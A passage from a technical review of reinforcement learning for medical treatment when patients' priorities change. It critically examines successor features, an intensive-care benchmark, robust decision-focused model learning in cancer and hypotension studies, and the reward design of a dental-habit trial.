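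A further problem in testing a decision transformer on past patients is that someone has to choose the target. *ClinSDT* takes it from the test patient's own record, so the target contains information about how the patient fared that a doctor choosing treatment would not have. The competing methods that work without targets are not given this information.

### Combining stored policies

The value of a fixed policy is linear in the weights, so a program can store each policy's results on every outcome and apply the weights later. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, build a method on this fact:

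1. Train a few policies, each for a different weighting.
2. For each policy, learn its *successor features* ψ(s, a), a list of the discounted total of every outcome after giving treatment a now and following that policy from then on. Fitted Q-evaluation can do this, one outcome at a time.
3. When new weights arrive, compute Q_w(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a) for every stored policy.
4. Give the treatment with the highest value under any of the stored policies, and compare again at the next decision.

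In this invented example, a hospital has stored two policies, one that prioritizes blood flow and one that prioritizes avoiding overload. A patient wants the two goals weighted equally.

| Treatment now | Policy followed afterwards | Blood flow | Freedom from overload | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | Flow first | 10 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Vasopressor | Flow first | 8 | 6 | 7.0 |
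| Fluids | Overload first | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Vasopressor | Overload first | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

On its own, the flow-first policy would give fluids now, for a total of 6.0, and the overload-first policy would give a vasopressor, for a total of 6.5. The combined policy gives a vasopressor because it could then follow the flow-first policy for a total of 7.0, more than either stored policy alone.

Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is worse than the best stored one by at most 2ε / (1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in any stored Q-value. With exact Q-values, this bound is zero. At γ = 0.98, as in Zhang and colleagues' hypotension study, errors of 0.1 could lower the total by up to 10 points, so the guarantee would be useless in an example where the totals differ by 0.5. The guarantee is also relative only to the stored policies. If a hospital trained all of them with most of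 the weight on survival, a patient who puts comfort first may still get poor advice.

Successor features assume that patients respond to treatment as before and that the reward is linear in the stored outcomes. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the equation holds only if those outcomes can represent the reward exactly. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) relaxes the linearity assumption by learning how often each outcome level will occur, not just the outcomes' totals. A patient who would tolerate up to three litres of excess fluid could then attach a heavy penalty to every hour above that amount.

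The method needs at least as much data as Q-learning, because it needs an estimate for every treatment under every stored policy. With five policies and 25 dose combinations, the fourth step picks the highest of 125 estimates, which makes it more likely to pick an overestimate. Barreto and colleagues tested the method on navigation tasks and a simulated robot arm, where a program can correct such errors by trying the action.

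All of these methods need new training if the designers left out an outcome. *TORA* (Li, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reduces that work by training a separate planning model for each outcome and combining the models according to the user's weights. A hospital that had forgotten fluid overload could train a model for it without retraining the others. In tests on standard benchmarks for offline learning with several objectives, TORA performed about as well as methods that require fixed weights.

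### A benchmark on intensive-care records

Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, compared conditioned and fixed policies on MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital records from Boston. They tested eleven weightings of two outcomes, mortality and length of stay, with the weight on mortality rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

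Three of the methods took the weights as an input: a decision transformer and two versions of conservative Q-learning, which Bansal and Sharma call CPQL. Conditioned CPQL appends the weights to the patient's state, while Adaptive CPQL uses them to control how the network processes the state. The three fixed baselines were ordinary conservative Q-learning, double Q-learning and a policy that imitated clinicians. Bansal and Sharma used equal weights in the reward for the baselines, although imitation doesn't use a reward.

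The first table gives estimates from weighted importance sampling at four of the weightings. The number in brackets is the full width of the confidence interval.

| Method | Mortality weight 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 0.909 (0.015) | 0.560 (0.307) | 0.899 (0.768) | 0.913 (0.621) |
| Conditioned CPQL | 0.911 (0.038) | 0.740 (0.370) | 0.471 (0.843) | 0.707 (0.918) |
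| Adaptive CPQL | 0.912 (0.007) | 0.887 (0.355) | 0.760 (0.786) | 0.760 (0.889) |
| Imitation of clinicians | 0.904 (0.005) | 0.561 (0.313) | 0.131 (0.685) | 0.045 (0.824) |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.883 (0.022) | 0.883 (0.017) | 0.883 (0.009) | 0.883 (0.005) |
| Double Q-learning | 0.664 (0.002) | 0.664 (0.002) | 0.664 (0.018) | 0.664 (0.002) |

The second table gives estimates from fitted Q-evaluation, whose intervals were at most 0.003 wide.

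| Method | Mortality weight 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 0.588 | 0.643 | 0.612 | 0.575 | 0.555 | 0.529 |
| Conditioned CPQL | 0.259 | 0.238 | 0.292 | 0.323 | 0.240 | 0.352 |
| Adaptive CPQL | 0.342 | 0.320 | 0.337 | 0.255 | 0.381 | 0.325 |
| Imitation of clinicians | 0.601 | 0.594 | 0.587 | 0.565 | 0.543 | 0.529 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.590 | 0.581 | 0.572 | 0.546 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
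| Double Q-learning | 0.567 | 0.568 | 0.569 | 0.571 | 0.572 | 0.574 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that the transformer is more flexible than the fixed baselines and beats the two CPQL methods at nearly every weighting. Fitted Q-evaluation supports the claim about CPQL, since the transformer scores higher at all eleven weightings. Importance sampling places it below both CPQL methods at five of the eleven, and last of all six methods when mortality has a weight of 0.4. It ranks first only when that weight is 0.6 or more, where its intervals are 0.27 to 0.77 wide.

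Those intervals are wide because the records contain very little information about how the new policies would affect deaths. For Conditioned CPQL, the width grows almost in proportion to the weight on mortality, from 0.096 at a weight of 0.1 to 0.467 at 0.5 and 0.918 at 1.0. The last interval is wider than the gap between the best and worst scores in the first table. Importance sampling can therefore estimate the effect on length of stay quite precisely, but it can't rank the policies on survival.

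The evidence that the transformer outperforms the fixed baselines is also weak. Under fitted Q-evaluation, it beats all three at seven of the eleven weightings. Its lead is between 0.025 and 0.049 at mortality weights from 0.1 to 0.4, but only 0.001 at 0.6 and 0.7. At 0.8 and above, double Q-learning does better, even though it never receives the new weights. When only mortality counts, the transformer scores 0.529, the same as a policy that imitates clinicians, while double Q-learning scores 0.574.

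### What a flat score means

By importance sampling, conservative Q-learning scores 0.883 at every weighting and double Q-learning scores 0.664. A fixed policy would not by itself explain these constant scores. It gives the same treatments at every weighting, but as the weights shift, its total should follow a straight line from its score on length of stay to its score on mortality. That line is flat only if the two scores are equal. Bansal and Sharma nonetheless say that baselines such as imitation and conservative Q-learning perform much the same at every weighting because they learned a fixed trade-off.

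It would be a strange coincidence if two different policies each had the same score for length of stay as for mortality, to three decimal places. The evaluation may have kept the training setup for these two baselines, which weighted the two rewards equally. In that case, their scores are comparable with the transformer's only at a weight of 0.5, where conservative Q-learning has 0.883 and the transformer 0.881. Or each estimate may depend on a few past patients whose two rewards were the same. Fitted Q-evaluation gives conservative Q-learning different scores, 0.590 for length of stay and 0.502 for mortality.

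The imitation policy also ignores the weights, yet its importance-sampling score falls from 0.904 to 0.045, the largest change of any method. A change in score is therefore not evidence that a policy adapts to the weights. The two estimators also give very different values for this policy's effect on mortality, 0.045 and 0.529. A policy this close to past practice should be the easiest to evaluate, so this difference casts doubt on both tables.

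The transformer seems to make poor use of the weights it receives. By fitted Q-evaluation, it scores 0.588, 0.643 and 0.612 at mortality weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The policy it produces at 0.1 is fixed, so that policy's total changes linearly with the mortality weight. Since the total is 0.643 at 0.1, it must be at least 0.643 at one or both of the other weights. By these estimates, a doctor whose true weight was 0 or 0.2 would, in at least one of those cases, do better to enter 0.1. Either the transformer doesn't pick the best policy for the weights it receives, or the estimates are off by much more than their intervals suggest.

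The benchmark also doesn't compare the conditioned policy with the collection of ordinary policies it is supposed to replace, each trained for one weighting. Its baselines were all trained at the same weighting. Hospital records don't contain weights for past treatment courses, and the benchmark doesn't report how these were assigned or how the transformer's targets were chosen.

### Does treatment change in the right direction?

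Bansal and Sharma report weighted totals but not the separate estimates for mortality and length of stay, or which treatments changed, so their tables can't show whether the policies responded sensibly to a higher weight on mortality. The separate estimates would allow a simple check, because with two outcomes the best policy for a higher weight on survival never has worse survival than the best policy for a lower weight.

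De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose a similar test for any number of outcomes. They ran a conditioned policy at 30 weightings and measured the rank correlation between the weight on each outcome and how much of that outcome the policy delivered. A correlation of 1 means that more weight always brought more of the outcome, and −1 means that it always brought less. In Tetris, the three correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, one was 0.96 but another was −0.66, so putting more weight on that second outcome tended to bring less of it.

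The usual measures did not detect this failure. In Snake, a program that ignored the weights scored 1.990 on expected utility, slightly above the conditioned policy's 1.971. For each weighting, expected utility uses the best of all the policy's results, including those produced under other weights. *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization* likewise reports that policies trained for several objectives often lack precise control over the trade-off.

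Rank correlation can also make a good policy look bad. If two outcomes improve together, as symptoms and quality of life seemed to in the CATIE analysis, the correlations can be low even for a perfect policy. Showing doctors the recommended treatments next to the correlations would help.

There is little evidence from health care. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study of Thai health budgets, estimated sensible trade-offs between cost and health. The plan that maximised health would cost 23.4 billion baht and prevent the loss of 912,000 years of healthy life, compared with 17.1 billion baht and 872,000 years for the most cost-effective plan. These results are for spending plans, so they provide little evidence about treating individual patients.

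*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a clinical test, with a system that doses insulin for type 1 diabetes, but the system retunes a policy for each new preference instead of taking weights as an input. A patient looks at past glucose readings and draws a line beneath them to show how close each moment was to her goal. A network learns a reward from the line, and the system adjusts its doses while staying near a policy trained for safety. The patient can set the strength of her preference with a slider.

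Emerson and colleagues tested this on three virtual patients, with formulas in place of human drawings. They tried three goals: more time in the healthy glucose range, less time below it, and steadier glucose. They labelled the data in three ways for each goal, and the chosen measure moved in the intended direction in all nine attempts. Time in range, for example, rose by 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points.

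The doses did not always follow the request. In one experiment, the drawn reward favored more insulin in the two hours before meals, but the system gave the extra insulin after the meal. Time in range after meals still rose from 33.2% to 44.2%, so a patient who checked only her glucose would think that the system had done what she asked. Emerson and colleagues suggest that the training data were too uniform, since the controller that produced them had varied its doses about half as much before meals as after.

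The system also performed well when Emerson and colleagues reversed 80% of the labels. They present this as robustness to patients' mistakes, and attribute it partly to the caution of offline learning and partly to goals that resembled the earlier controller's. But if the system pursues the original goal even when most of the labels oppose it, the labels can't have much influence. A patient who did want a different goal from the earlier controller's might have just as little influence on her treatment.

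## Can a model of the patient be reused when the reward changes?

A preference-conditioned policy learns which treatment to give, so its training has to include the possible reward weights. A hospital could instead keep a model of how patients respond to treatment, which doesn't depend on the weights, and use it to plan a new policy whenever the weights change. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* gives the example of a cancer model from a hospital that prioritizes efficacy over limiting side effects. A palliative care unit with the opposite priorities could reuse the model with its own weights.

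Planning with a model also works for goals that no weighted sum can express, such as a firm limit on swelling, as long as the model predicts swelling.

### What a simple model leaves out

With a perfect model of the disease, a planner could find the best policy for any reward weights. Real models simplify the disease, sometimes on purpose. A model with few parameters needs less data, and doctors can read it and object to relationships that make no sense. Detailed simulators can be slow, expensive or controlled by another institution.

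A simple model of the patient will be wrong about some things, and how researchers fit it determines which ones. If they fit it to do well under one reward, its errors will tend to fall on whatever that reward ignores. For example, a model fit for a reward based on blood pressure might predict blood pressure well and consciousness badly, and nobody would notice until a doctor asked for a treatment plan that protects consciousness.

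### Three ways to fit the same model

*Maximum likelihood*, the standard approach, chooses the parameters θ under which the patient courses in the data are most probable. Because it does not account for how the model will be used, it may use a simple model's limited capacity to represent a treatment that no good policy would give, and fail to distinguish between the two best options.

*Decision-focused learning* evaluates a model by the results of the plans made with it. A planner computes the best policy for the model and a given reward, then tries that policy in the true environment. Training searches for the model parameters whose policy earns the most reward. Wang, Shah and colleagues describe this as embedding the optimisation problem in the training, and they cite findings that it can improve decisions and help with unseen tasks. However, generalising to an unseen task with the same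 goal is easier than generalising to a new goal, and training for one reward gives no reason to expect success with another.

Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) proposed a third method in *Robust Decision-Focused Learning for Reward Transfer*. Many different models can lead to equally good plans for one reward, so the researchers look for one of these models that also leads to good plans for other rewards.

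Let J_w(θ) be the true return, under weights w, of the policy that a planner derives from model θ for those same weights. As before, w0 stands for the learning-phase weights. Decision-focused learning maximises J_w0(θ). The robust version solves

maximise the average of J_w(θ) over a range of w, subject to J_w0(θ) ≥ δ

where δ is a floor that protects patients whose weights match the original ones. The 2024 paper prints this objective as a minimisation, which would select the model with the worst average return. The 2023 version correctly has a maximisation.

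*POPCORN*, the hypotension study whose reward came from one physician, falls between these methods. It fits its model to the data as well as possible while requiring good returns under a single fixed reward, so nothing ensures that the model will still work well if the reward weights later change a lot.

### Training across a range of weights

In practice, the program replaces the floor with a second term and maximises

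average of J_w(θ) + λ · (J_w0(θ) − δ)

At λ = 0, only the average over the range matters. As λ grows, the learning-phase return dominates and the method approaches ordinary decision-focused learning. A designer can try several fixed values of λ, or let the program adjust λ during training depending on whether the model meets the floor.

The training loop has five steps:

1. Choose evenly spaced weights across the range that doctors want to support, and add the learning-phase weights.
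2. For each of these weights, use the current model to plan the best policy.
3. Measure each policy's return in the true environment.
4. Adjust the model's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the objective.
5. Repeat from the second step until the model settles.

When a patient's weights are known, the planner runs once more with the finished model. It no longer needs the true environment.

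The fourth step is the hardest, because the parameters affect the return only through the planner's choice. Suppose a model values a dose d at −(d − 2θ)². The planner then picks d = 2θ. The true value of a dose is −(d − 5)², so the best dose is really 5. At θ = 1 the planned dose is 2, and the true value rises 6 times as fast as the dose. To find how fast the planned dose rises with θ, the program uses the fact that the model's value is flat at its peak, which gives

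−(∂²V/∂d²)⁻¹ · ∂²V/∂d∂θ = −4 / (−2) = 2

where V is the model's value. The true value therefore rises 6 × 2 = 12 times as fast as θ, and training increases θ until it reaches 2.5 and the dose is right. Nothing in this calculation checks whether θ = 2.5 makes accurate predictions.

The number of plans grows quickly with the number of outcomes. Weights in steps of 0.1 give 11 combinations for two outcomes and 286 for four, and every round of training needs a plan for each combination. Sharma and colleagues could compute these plans in parallel but acknowledge that this helps only up to a point. An intermediate version of the work, *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, instead trained one neural network to estimate the value of treatments for every combination of weights. It tested this method on a simulator of HIV treatment with four outcomes (viral load,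 immune response and the burden of two drug classes), where the robust model again achieved higher reward across the range of weights than the other two models.

### One parameter for two step sizes

A simple artificial environment shows why decision-focused models can fail. An agent starts at (0, 0) and at each step moves along one of two axes. A step covers 1.5 units on the first axis and 5 on the second, but the model must use the same step length for both.

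One reward depends only on the first coordinate and is 5 when that coordinate is at most 2.5 and −1 above that. The other depends only on the second coordinate, s. It rises as (20/17)·s² − 1 up to s = 13, then drops to −201. During learning, the weight w on the first reward is 1, so this drop has no effect on training.

The decision-focused model settles on 1.5, which is exactly right for the first axis. Suppose w then falls to 0.8 when the agent is at 10 on the second axis. The model predicts that another step leads to 11.5 and a higher reward, but the step actually leads to 15. If the agent has already passed 2.5 on the first axis, it goes from earning about 22.5 per step to losing 41.

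The 2023 version tested a slightly different first reward and weights from 0.5 to 1:

| Model | Step size | Return at w = 1 | Average return, w from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused | 1.5 | 51 | −11.0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 3.25 | 50 | 224.8 |
| Robust decision-focused | 3.5 | 50 | 225.2 |
| True model | 1.5 and 5 | 51 | 269.9 |

The robust model and maximum likelihood, which averages the two true step sizes, both lose 1 point at the original weight and avoid the disaster. They do so because the agent reaches 10 on the second axis after two steps, and any step size above 3 puts the next predicted position past 13. The example is good evidence against decision-focused learning, but almost no evidence for choosing the robust method over maximum likelihood.

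In the same world, how well a model performs under a new reward weight can also depend on luck. Sharma and colleagues found two decision-focused models that both scored 51 under the weight used in the learning phase. Under another weight, one scored about 15 and the other about 40, and a designer could not have known from the original training which to keep.

### Timing chemotherapy in a simulator

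The cancer simulator models a slow-growing brain tumour treated with the drug temozolomide. At each step the program decides whether to give the drug, based on the time, the drug's concentration in the body and three measurements of tumour tissue. One part of the reward function rewards shrinking the tumour, and the other penalises high drug concentrations. The learned model is linear, although the simulator uses a system of differential equations.

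The 2023 version reports returns for two learning-phase weights on tumour shrinkage, each with its own test range:

| Model | Return at 0.75 | Average, 0.5 to 1 | Return at 0.25 | Average, 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused | 12.4 | 8.0 | −6.4 | −6.9 |
| Maximum likelihood | −12.2 | −11.7 | −55.4 | −50.6 |
| Robust decision-focused | 11.0 | 10.1 | −5.4 | −5.2 |

Maximum likelihood does badly here, so its good result in the artificial world did not predict its performance in this one. For the range from 0.5 to 1, the robust model gains 2.1 on average and loses 1.4 at the learning-phase weight. If these were the only two models available, optimizing the objective would select the robust one whenever λ was below 1.5.

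At 0.25, the robust model gets a higher return than the decision-focused model (−5.4 against −6.4), even though decision-focused learning maximises exactly that return. This couldn't happen if both methods used the same kind of model and a perfect search. The gap is small compared with the variation between runs, but the same thing happened on a driving task. Some of the robust method's advantage may therefore come from a search that gets stuck less often, in which case a better search for the decision-focused model would narrow the gap.

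*Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* trains its models with a reward weight of 0.75 and tests them with weights from 0.5 to 1. When patients could tolerate only 4 to 6 doses, the robust model's plans shrank the tumour by about 35%, compared with 20% for the decision-focused model. With more doses, both models' plans shrank it by about 50%. Every dose was the same size and the plans used similar numbers of doses, so the difference at 4 to 6 doses must come mainly from when they were given.

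The paper also gives the shrinkage at each weight. It has two sets of results for the robust model with the same settings, presumably from different runs:

| Weight on shrinkage | Decision-focused | Robust, first set | Robust, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 18.6% | 39.8% | 32.7% |
| 0.60 | 19.8% | 46.9% | 39.3% |
| 0.68 | 14.6% | 48.9% | 44.2% |
| 0.70 | 38.6% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| 0.75 | 50.1% | 49.5% | 46.6% |
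| 1.00 | 54.5% | 52.4% | 51.3% |

At a weight of 0.5, the drug's burden counts as much as tumour shrinkage, so more shrinkage isn't necessarily better. The decision-focused model's plans clearly fail the earlier check that more weight on an outcome should never bring less of it, because shrinkage falls from 19.8% to 14.6% as the weight on it rises from 0.60 to 0.68. If a patient's weight on shrinkage fell from 0.75 to 0.68, the tumour would shrink by a seventh instead of by half. The robust model has only small dips of this kind. Above 0.75, though, the decision-focused model shrinks the tumour slightly more than the robust model does, so a patient who cares about little else might prefer it.

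The floor on the learning-phase return made little difference in this simulator. Even with no floor, the robust model's return was about 95% of the decision-focused model's return at 0.75.

### Good plans from wrong predictions

Both decision-focused methods predict the next state much worse than maximum likelihood does. For drug concentration, the typical error is 0.14 units with maximum likelihood, 1.70 with the robust decision-focused method and 3.94 with the non-robust one.

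These errors are very large on this scale. In the maximum-likelihood model, each step keeps 76% of the old concentration, and a dose adds 0.76. If a patient took the drug at every step, the concentration would therefore level off at 0.76 / 0.24, or about 3.2 units. A constant guess of 1.6 would never be off by more than about 1.6, so the robust model predicts concentration no better than that guess.

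The robust model's errors still lead to useful plans. Its equation for concentration adds 0.13 at each time step, even without the drug. The planner therefore overestimates the concentration late in treatment and holds back doses, which suits patients who want to avoid side effects. The decision-focused model makes the opposite error, subtracting 0.10 per step.

This weakens one of the main arguments for a simple model, that doctors can inspect it. A doctor who read the robust model would find it falsely shows temozolomide building up by itself over time. She might reasonably reject the model for this, even though the false relationship is part of the reason its plans work. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* acknowledges that the relationship is inaccurate but still presents the model's readability as a strength.

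Wrong predictions would also prevent a hospital from using the model to tell a patient what to expect from each treatment, which she needs to know to choose her weights. The hospital couldn't detect changes in its patients by comparing predictions with results either, because the two would differ even if the patients hadn't changed. A sensible hospital would keep a second model, fitted by maximum likelihood, for both purposes, but staff would then have to work with two models that give different predictions for the same drug.

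### Low blood pressure in intensive care

The hypotension study in the 2024 paper is the only test of the method on real patients' records. It used 5,939 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, with 2,000 for training, 1,500 for validation and 2,439 for testing. Every patient had at least seven low blood pressure readings in their first 72 hours.

The state combines blood pressure, oxygen level, consciousness and creatinine, a marker of kidney function, each sorted into two or three levels. That gives 24 states. The treatments are the usual four combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and the model is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other under each treatment. One reward subtracts 10 points for low blood pressure and 10 or 20 for poor kidney function, and the other subtracts 10 each for low oxygen and reduced consciousness. (An appendix reverses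 the coding of consciousness, which must be a misprint, since the reward would then favour coma.)

The researchers trained the models with all the reward weight on blood pressure and kidney function (w = 1). For patients in a coma, they then set w to 0.25, which put three quarters of the weight on oxygen and consciousness. With this weighting, waking up was worth 7.5 points per step and restoring blood pressure 2.5. The decision-focused model's estimated return fell sharply as w moved away from 1. The maximum likelihood model's return was steadier but low throughout, and the robust model did best across the range. In one comatose patient's record, the robust model's plan matched the doctors' choice of vasopressors alone when consciousness improved.

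There was no simulator, so the program had to estimate each policy's return from past patients. It used a version of weighted importance sampling that handles each time step separately. The weight on a reward at the second step, for example, depends on how well a patient's first two treatments match the policy, rather than on the whole stay. This lets many patients contribute to the estimates of early rewards, though few still contribute to later ones. The two decision-focused methods also maximise this kind of estimate during training, while maximum likelihood never uses it. If the test uses the same kind of estimate, their scores partly reflect having learned the estimator's systematic errors, even though the test patients are new.

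It is also unclear whether this is a preference shift. The learning-phase reward gave no weight to oxygen or consciousness, and it is hard to believe that any doctor ever wanted that. The change to w = 0.25 looks more like a correction to a misspecified reward. It is also an especially hard test for decision-focused learning, because the training objective did not reward modeling those two outcomes accurately. A hospital whose original reward gave each outcome some weight would probably see a smaller drop.

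The new weight came from the researchers rather than from patients' families. Fluids and vasopressors are also an indirect way to restore consciousness, which in intensive care depends heavily on sedation and the original injury. Neither is included in the model's state. If doctors reduced sedation at the same time as they changed a vasopressor, any resulting improvement in consciousness would appear in the records to be an effect of the vasopressor.

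Some of the model's errors arise because a patient's next blood pressure in the records depends on the previous state as well as the current one, which breaks the Markov assumption. The robust model compensates by learning some transitions that run opposite to the average in the data. Another remedy would be to include the previous state alongside the current one, which makes 576 combinations instead of 24. The table would be harder to read and would need more data, but it wouldn't need these inaccurate transitions.

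### What the theorem proves

*Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* includes a theorem that is supposed to explain why the robust model transfers better. It limits the gap between the best achievable value and the value that the model predicts. Let ε_w be the model's largest one-step error under weights w, and let r_max be the largest possible reward. The limits are:

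| Model | At the learning-phase weights | At other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused | ε_w / (1 − γ) | γ · r_max / (1 − γ)² |
| Robust | ε_w / (1 − γ) | ε_w / (1 − γ) |

The paper calls the robust model's limit tighter because training reduces its ε_w at every weight in the range, while the decision-focused model's limit, the top-right entry, is a constant. But the proof of that constant doesn't use any property of decision-focused learning, so it holds for every model, including one with random parameters. The smaller limit also holds for every model, including a decision-focused one, if we use that model's own ε_w at each weight. The theorem therefore compares a limit based on the robust model's ε_w with a generic limit for the decision-focused model.

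The generic limit is also too loose to be informative. In the paper's numerical example, rewards range from 0 to 40 and γ is 0.9, so the limit is 0.9 × 40 / 0.01 = 3,600. But no policy in that example can be worth more than 40 / 0.1 = 400, so the gap cannot exceed 400.

A fairer comparison is between the robust model's limit and the decision-focused model's actual gap. The example makes this comparison for a made-up process with 20 states and a learning-phase weight of 0.2. The robust model's limit is below that gap only for weights above 0.8. For weights between 0.2 and 0.8, the theorem doesn't establish which model is better.

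Even there, the gap measures how accurately a model predicts value, and decision-focused learning can sacrifice that accuracy for better decisions. If a model undervalued every treatment by 100 points, its gap would be 100 but its policy would still be perfect. The evidence for the robust method therefore has to come from the experiments.

### The average and the worst case

Because the robust method maximises an average, it can perform poorly for patients at one end of the range. The floor doesn't protect them, because it applies only to the learning-phase weights.

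The average also gives more influence to weights that produce large returns, because the objective adds up raw returns. In the artificial world, returns are around 50 when only the first reward counts and can reach several hundred when the second one counts. The paper rescales returns to a common range when it compares the finished models, but the printed objective doesn't include this step.

Reward-robust reinforcement learning guards against the worst case instead. It usually takes the model of the disease as given and looks for a single policy that does acceptably under every reward in some set. The result depends on which rewards the designer allows. Let μ(s, a) be how often a policy gives treatment a in state s, so that its total reward is the sum of μ(s, a) · R(s, a). If the true rewards can differ from R by any amounts whose squares add up to at most c², the worst possible total is

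Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a) − c · √(Σ μ(s, a)²)

The subtracted term is largest when a policy always gives the same treatment. Suppose a policy chooses once between two drugs worth 6 and 5.8, with c = 1. Always giving the better drug guarantees 6 − 1 = 5, while choosing by coin toss guarantees 5.9 − 0.71 = 5.19. Guarding against a wrong reward therefore has the same effect as a penalty that spreads choices across treatments. *Regularized Policies Are Reward Robust*, a 2021 paper by Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, states this link in its title and is cited in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*.

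This kind of safety suits medicine awkwardly, and it also guards against reward changes that a shift in priorities can't cause. The formula lets the reward for each drug be wrong independently, whereas new weights on the same two outcomes can only move the reward along a line between them. Planning for the worst case over the plausible weights is less pessimistic and leads to compromises like the moderate regimen in the three-regimen example.

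The model itself could also be trained to protect against the worst case. The training loop would stay the same, except that the fourth step would improve the return at whichever weight currently has the largest loss. Losses could be measured against the returns of the separate decision-focused models that the researchers already train as benchmarks for each deployment weight. Checking only the two ends of the range was enough for the three fixed regimens, but it wouldn't be enough here because a reused model produces a new policy at every weight. For example, the decision-focused cancer plans shrank the tumour least at a weight of 0.68, well inside the range.

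Someone also has to set the range of weights, and Sharma and colleagues assume that doctors can name reasonable limits even if they can't say how common each weight is. They admit that the right limits may not be obvious. A range based on one ward's patients could easily exclude the next ward's, and the method has no guarantees outside that range. A very wide range has a drawback too, because a model with few parameters has to work for more goals and may work less well for each.

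### Would stored policies do as well?

In the simulator studies, the researchers had unlimited use of the true environment during training, so they could have trained a policy in it directly for each weight on the grid and stored the results. These policies would avoid the errors of a simple model, and a hospital could look up the nearest one or combine several with successor features. The experiments compare the robust model only with other models of the same simple kind, so they don't show how much performance is lost by using a simple model instead of training directly in the simulator.

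A reusable model does have some advantages over stored policies. It can plan for weights between the grid points, and in the cancer simulator a new plan took less than a second. It could also plan for a reward nobody foresaw, such as a firm limit on drug concentration. But robust training covers only the listed outcomes over the stated range, and a model that predicts concentration no better than a constant guess would be a poor basis for enforcing such a limit. For a goal that the training did not cover, a model fitted to predict patients accurately seems safer, even if its plans for the old goals are worse.

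## How do systems used with patients handle a change of priorities?

Most reinforcement learning systems used with patients encourage healthy habits, usually through messages on a phone. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists trials for physical activity, weight loss, chronic pain, smoking, cannabis use and taking medicines as prescribed. Systems that choose drug doses for real patients are much rarer, and the first trial of RL-DITR, which sets insulin doses, included only 16 people. None of the trials described here tested what happens when patients' priorities change, but they show who chose the reward and when anyone could correct it.

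### Two decisions a day about a toothbrush

Oralytics combines a phone app with an electric toothbrush that records how people brush. Its first trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, for 70 days each. Twice a day, a program decided whether to send each patient a prompt, such as feedback on recent brushing or news of a gift to their favourite charity.

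The program was a *contextual bandit*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that treats each decision separately:

1. Each morning, describe every participant by the time of day of the decision, their brushing and prompts over the past week, and whether they opened the app the day before.
2. Use a regression, shared by all participants, to predict how much more reward a prompt would bring than no prompt.
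3. Turn this prediction and its uncertainty into a probability of sending the prompt, always above 0 and below 1, and decide at random with that probability.
4. Every Sunday, refit the regression to everyone's data.

The policy could change every week, but the reward formula stayed the same. US rules require researchers to register a publicly funded trial in advance, and Trella and colleagues wanted to avoid ad hoc changes that would leave other scientists unsure which program the trial had tested.

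### The price of a message

Two years earlier, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, had explained how they built the reward. It starts from a measure of brushing quality:

quality = min(seconds of brushing − seconds of excessive pressure, 180)

Dentists recommend brushing for two minutes twice a day, but under this formula a three-minute session and a missed one count the same as two 90-second sessions. They also recommend brushing all four quadrants of the mouth. The designers considered including this but left it out because the pilot study had usable data on it for only about 82% of sessions. As a result, two minutes spent only on the front teeth would get full credit.

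The reward then subtracts a penalty for each prompt if the participant has recently had many. The table shows the penalties the designers planned in 2022, in seconds of brushing.

| Share of recent decisions that led to a prompt | Recent quality up to 111 | Recent quality above 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Between 50% and 80% | 0 | 100 |
| Above 80% | 100 | 200 |

These penalties are large. If a participant would brush for 120 seconds anyway, a prompt could add at most 60, so a penalty of 100 outweighs any possible gain. The program may still send the prompt, because its linear regression can't reproduce a sudden jump at a threshold and it always keeps some chance of sending.

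The cost is there because a bandit ignores the future. In a full Markov decision process, a prompt is worth sending only if its immediate benefit exceeds the future value it destroys, which is

E[V(next state) | no prompt] − E[V(next state) | prompt]

A bandit algorithm treats this difference as zero. Trella and colleagues call their cost term a crude proxy for the difference, because people who receive too many messages may stop responding.

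The cost term therefore represents brushing that will be lost later, not annoyance as an outcome in itself. The designers compared possible values for it only by how much brushing resulted, so a participant who came to hate the messages but kept brushing would not count as a loss. If participants decided that being left alone mattered in itself, the designers could raise the cost term, but their method for choosing its size would no longer apply.

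Experts on the team set the thresholds, taking the figure of 111 from the median brushing time in an earlier study. They then chose the size of the penalties using a simulator based on 13 people. None of these people had received a prompt, so the team had to assume how well prompts would work and how quickly people would tire of them. In the simulator, passing a threshold reduced the effect of later prompts to 80%, 50% or 0% of its original size for at least a week.

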